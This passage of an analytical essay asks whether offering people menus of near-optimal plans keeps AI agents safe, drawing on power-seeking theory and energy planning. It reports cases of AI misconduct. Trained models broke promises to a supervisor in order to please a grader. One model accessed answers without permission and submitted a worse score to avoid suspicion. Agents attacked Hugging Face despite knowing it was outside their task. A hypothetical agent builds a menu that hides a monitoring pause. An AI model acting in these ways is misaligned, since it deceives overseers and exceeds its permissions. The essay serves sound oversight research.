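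Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can die immediately, or stay alive and then reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The satisficer in the table picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
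|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 67% |
| Satisfice | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The average is the same in every row because rearranging the values treats all three outcomes alike, and two of the three involve survival. By this measure, the tendency to survive is the same whether the agent maximises, follows a milder rule or chooses at random. Choosing at random here means picking a final outcome at random and then achieving it, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

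The theorem does not cover a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour, because its base distribution is not uniform. Suppose the base distribution in the game gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. A 0.5-quantilizer then picks death at least 96% of the time under all six arrangements. Similarly, if people seldom seize power in the base distribution, this can make the quantilizer unlikely to seize power, even though more outcomes require it than not.

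This protection weakens if ordinary plans rarely work. Suppose a million human attempts at a hard task include 100 successes, and 20 of those involve taking over someone else's computers. A quantilizer that always picks a success needs a q of 0.0001, and it takes over the computers 20% of the time, compared with 20 in a million for the human attempts. Its designers therefore need to know how common the harm is among successful plans.

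Turner and Tadepalli do not claim to prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. They write that their result is no cause for concern if the agent's goals match people's interests, and that it does not apply if the agent is not retargetable. They speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable agents, because developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. An early learning algorithm, for example, could not leave the first room of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward could not send it elsewhere.

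The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems support fears of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) mainly discusses a 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli generalised, but he expects many of his objections to apply to the generalisation too. One objection is that a tendency to keep options open falls far short of a tendency to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few rob banks, because they care about other things too.

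Another objection uses a thought experiment in which designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where an agent can only do things like count sheep. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland. It has more options than the outside world, so by the same counting argument most agents should go there and stay. If they would, designers have an easy fix. If they would not, because the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

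Thorstad also objects that rearranging the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals little about which values it is likely to have. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. This is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to predict a real agent, because developers do not assign values to outcomes by shuffling them.

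Thorstad's evidence that training gives language models better values is weaker. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so even though their records show they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

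In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier work by Thorstad and finds an element of truth in convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would tend to seek power. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing them at random. Under these assumptions, power helps with most goals, but it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

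A program that schedules computing jobs has no such chance, so convergence gives little reason to expect all its good plans to be dangerous. If an agent is very capable and has wide access to computers and money, its designers can't assume that a safe plan scores nearly as well as the best one. They would have to search for such a plan, and the agent may be the only system able to do that.

### What the generator favours

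A solver has no stake in which plan people choose. It tends to return plans that exploit errors in the model, but once the island's planners correct the price of the cable, the solver stops favouring the cable. The people involved may be less neutral, since a company or ministry that pays for a study can influence its inputs.

A trained agent may have a stake of its own, because training can make its behaviour depend on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

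Two copies of each snapshot were trained on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. Each copy was then given a coding task that it needed a restricted tool to finish, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Snapshot | Broke promise, grader rewards finished tasks | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
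|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot mostly followed the preferences it attributed to the grader, even when the developers wanted the opposite. The team also tested preferences about coding style, such as which of two kinds of loop to use, and the models' tendency to follow the grader again rose during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

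To check the method, the team applied it to models that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that the measured gap in one model rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results do not describe models that OpenAI has released, because developers normally add safety training. But that training may not remove the problem. A model that correctly predicts what its graders want earns the same reward as one whose goals match its developers' goals, so training can't easily distinguish between them.

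Højmark and colleagues did not test menus of plans. Still, a menu is one more piece of work that someone judges, and an agent that has learned to please its judge could shape it. Take the scheduling agent again, which can save €100 a night by pausing the security monitoring. Suppose its training rewarded plans that managers approved, and managers usually approved the cheapest. It might offer these three:

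- pause some background services, for €1,000
- rent servers from an expensive supplier, for €1,400
- postpone all the jobs for a week, with penalties of €3,000

Every price is accurate, and the "background services" do include the monitoring. A sensible manager picks the first plan. The manager could have kept the monitoring for €1,100, but that plan is not on the menu. If the agent itself supplies the plans, random selection does not help and the N/q limit on hidden costs does not apply.

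The company could have a separate solver build the menu, or use one to look for good plans that the agent left out. Either method would find the missing €1,100 plan, because scheduling is simple enough to model. Open-ended work, such as running a research project, has no complete model. For such work, the company could ask a second agent for plans, though one with similar training might leave out the same ones.

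Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents stop merely gaming their evaluation and start damaging the evaluation system itself. Their formal analysis of this change is only partial.

### Judging long plans

An energy planner can describe a plan with a map and a few capacities, but a large set of plans can still be hard to interpret. An AI agent's plan may consist of thousands of actions or a large program. The operating system kernel in SpecBench, for example, has about 110,000 lines. If a careful reviewer reads 500 lines an hour, reviewing one version takes 220 hours, and reviewing ten takes more than a year of full-time work.

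The reviewer could rely on a summary or on test results, but both can mislead. Anyone who relied on the visible tests would have picked the false compiler over the genuine one.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge agents' plans. In the 2025 *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 248 people worked with a language model on everyday tasks such as booking flights and were quick to trust plans that merely looked plausible. No published experiment seems to have given people several plans from a capable agent, some of them harmful, and measured how often they chose a safe one. Designers most need to know this rate, because a menu is safer than a single random draw only if the person notices bad plans often enough.

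The indirect evidence is discouraging. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and that it gets harder as the gap widens, especially when the system works at great speed and scale. The report also warns that an AI system may give an answer that it knows is wrong but that withstands human scrutiny.

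Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which this kind of scrutiny influenced a model's work. An Anthropic model gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone comparing results would have seen a believable score.

Reading the agent's reasoning catches some of these cases. On tests designed to reveal the behaviour, two o3 snapshots took actions aimed at pleasing the grader in 39–42% of runs but expressed thoughts about the grader in only 30–32%. Models can also recognise such a test and behave accordingly. One model, for example, reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

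A short menu of plans can make some dangers easier to see than a single plan would. If one plan pauses the monitoring and another costs €100 more but keeps it running, the difference draws attention to the monitoring. This works when the plans are short or when software can reliably list their differences. For long plans, Google DeepMind intends to use AI systems to help with oversight. These systems could help people check more, but they need to be reliable too, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that the AI systems they used often were not.

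### Carrying out the chosen plan

The history of European electricity systems shows that countries seldom build exactly what a model recommends. Lombardi and colleagues note that most studies of near-optimal plans design a system for a single future year and leave out the steps needed to reach it. A shortage of workers or materials can also prevent a country from building as fast as the plan requires.

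But countries depart from their plans slowly and mostly in public. A wind farm needs permits, money and years of construction, and people living nearby can object before construction starts. If gas prices rise, the next government can change the plan. Some decisions are hard to reverse, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, but people usually have time to argue about them first.

An agent can act much faster than anyone can object. If it takes 10,000 actions and each independently has a 99.99% chance of matching the plan, the chance that all of them match is 37%. A departure may be harmless, such as saving a file under a different name, or permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a database. By the time OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for at least a week.

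The agent may also depart from the plan on purpose. The o3 snapshot that promised not to use the restricted tool in effect announced a plan and then did something else. A plan can also include a step that starts another agent, and approving the plan does not control what that agent does, as with the satisficer that builds a maximiser. When one choice affects the next, the limits on hidden cost can multiply across decisions.

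A country chooses its power system once in several decades, but a scheduling agent makes a new plan every night. This speed is also an advantage when the agent's mistakes are small, visible and reversible, because the company can learn from far more plans than energy planners can. But repetition is dangerous when a mistake stays hidden or can't be undone.

Google DeepMind's report distinguishes mistakes by an AI agent from cases where the agent knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. In its example of a mistake, an agent that runs a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. For mistakes, the report recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as checking each action before it takes effect, introducing systems in stages and keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes. For deliberate violations, it proposes treating the agent like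 an untrusted employee, with monitoring and restricted access.

The company could restrict the agent's access by giving it permission only for the actions in the plan the manager chooses. If that plan keeps the monitoring running, the agent could not pause it. The agent would be less flexible, because it would have to ask for permission again whenever something unexpected happened. If the manager approved those requests without reading them, the restriction would offer little protection.

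The table applies the five premises to energy planning and to two kinds of AI system. Like the classical planners described earlier, a narrow planning tool searches an explicit model and gives its plans to a person. An autonomous agent writes its own plans and carries them out.

| Premise | Energy planning | Narrow AI planning tool | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person would notice what the objective leaves out | Often, if the results show places and effects | Often, if the task is familiar | Less often as the agent gains tools |
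| A nearly best plan avoids the harm | Often, and a solver can test it | A solver can test it | Uncertain, especially if avoiding shutdown improves the score |
| The generator does not favour harmful plans | True apart from exploits | True apart from exploits | Doubtful if the agent has learned to please its grader |
| The person can tell good plans from bad | Partly, because summaries hide some effects | Usually, if plans are short | Doubtful for large programs and long series of actions |
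| Execution follows the plan | Often not, but people have years to respond | Depends on the person who carries it out | Not without limits on what the agent can do |
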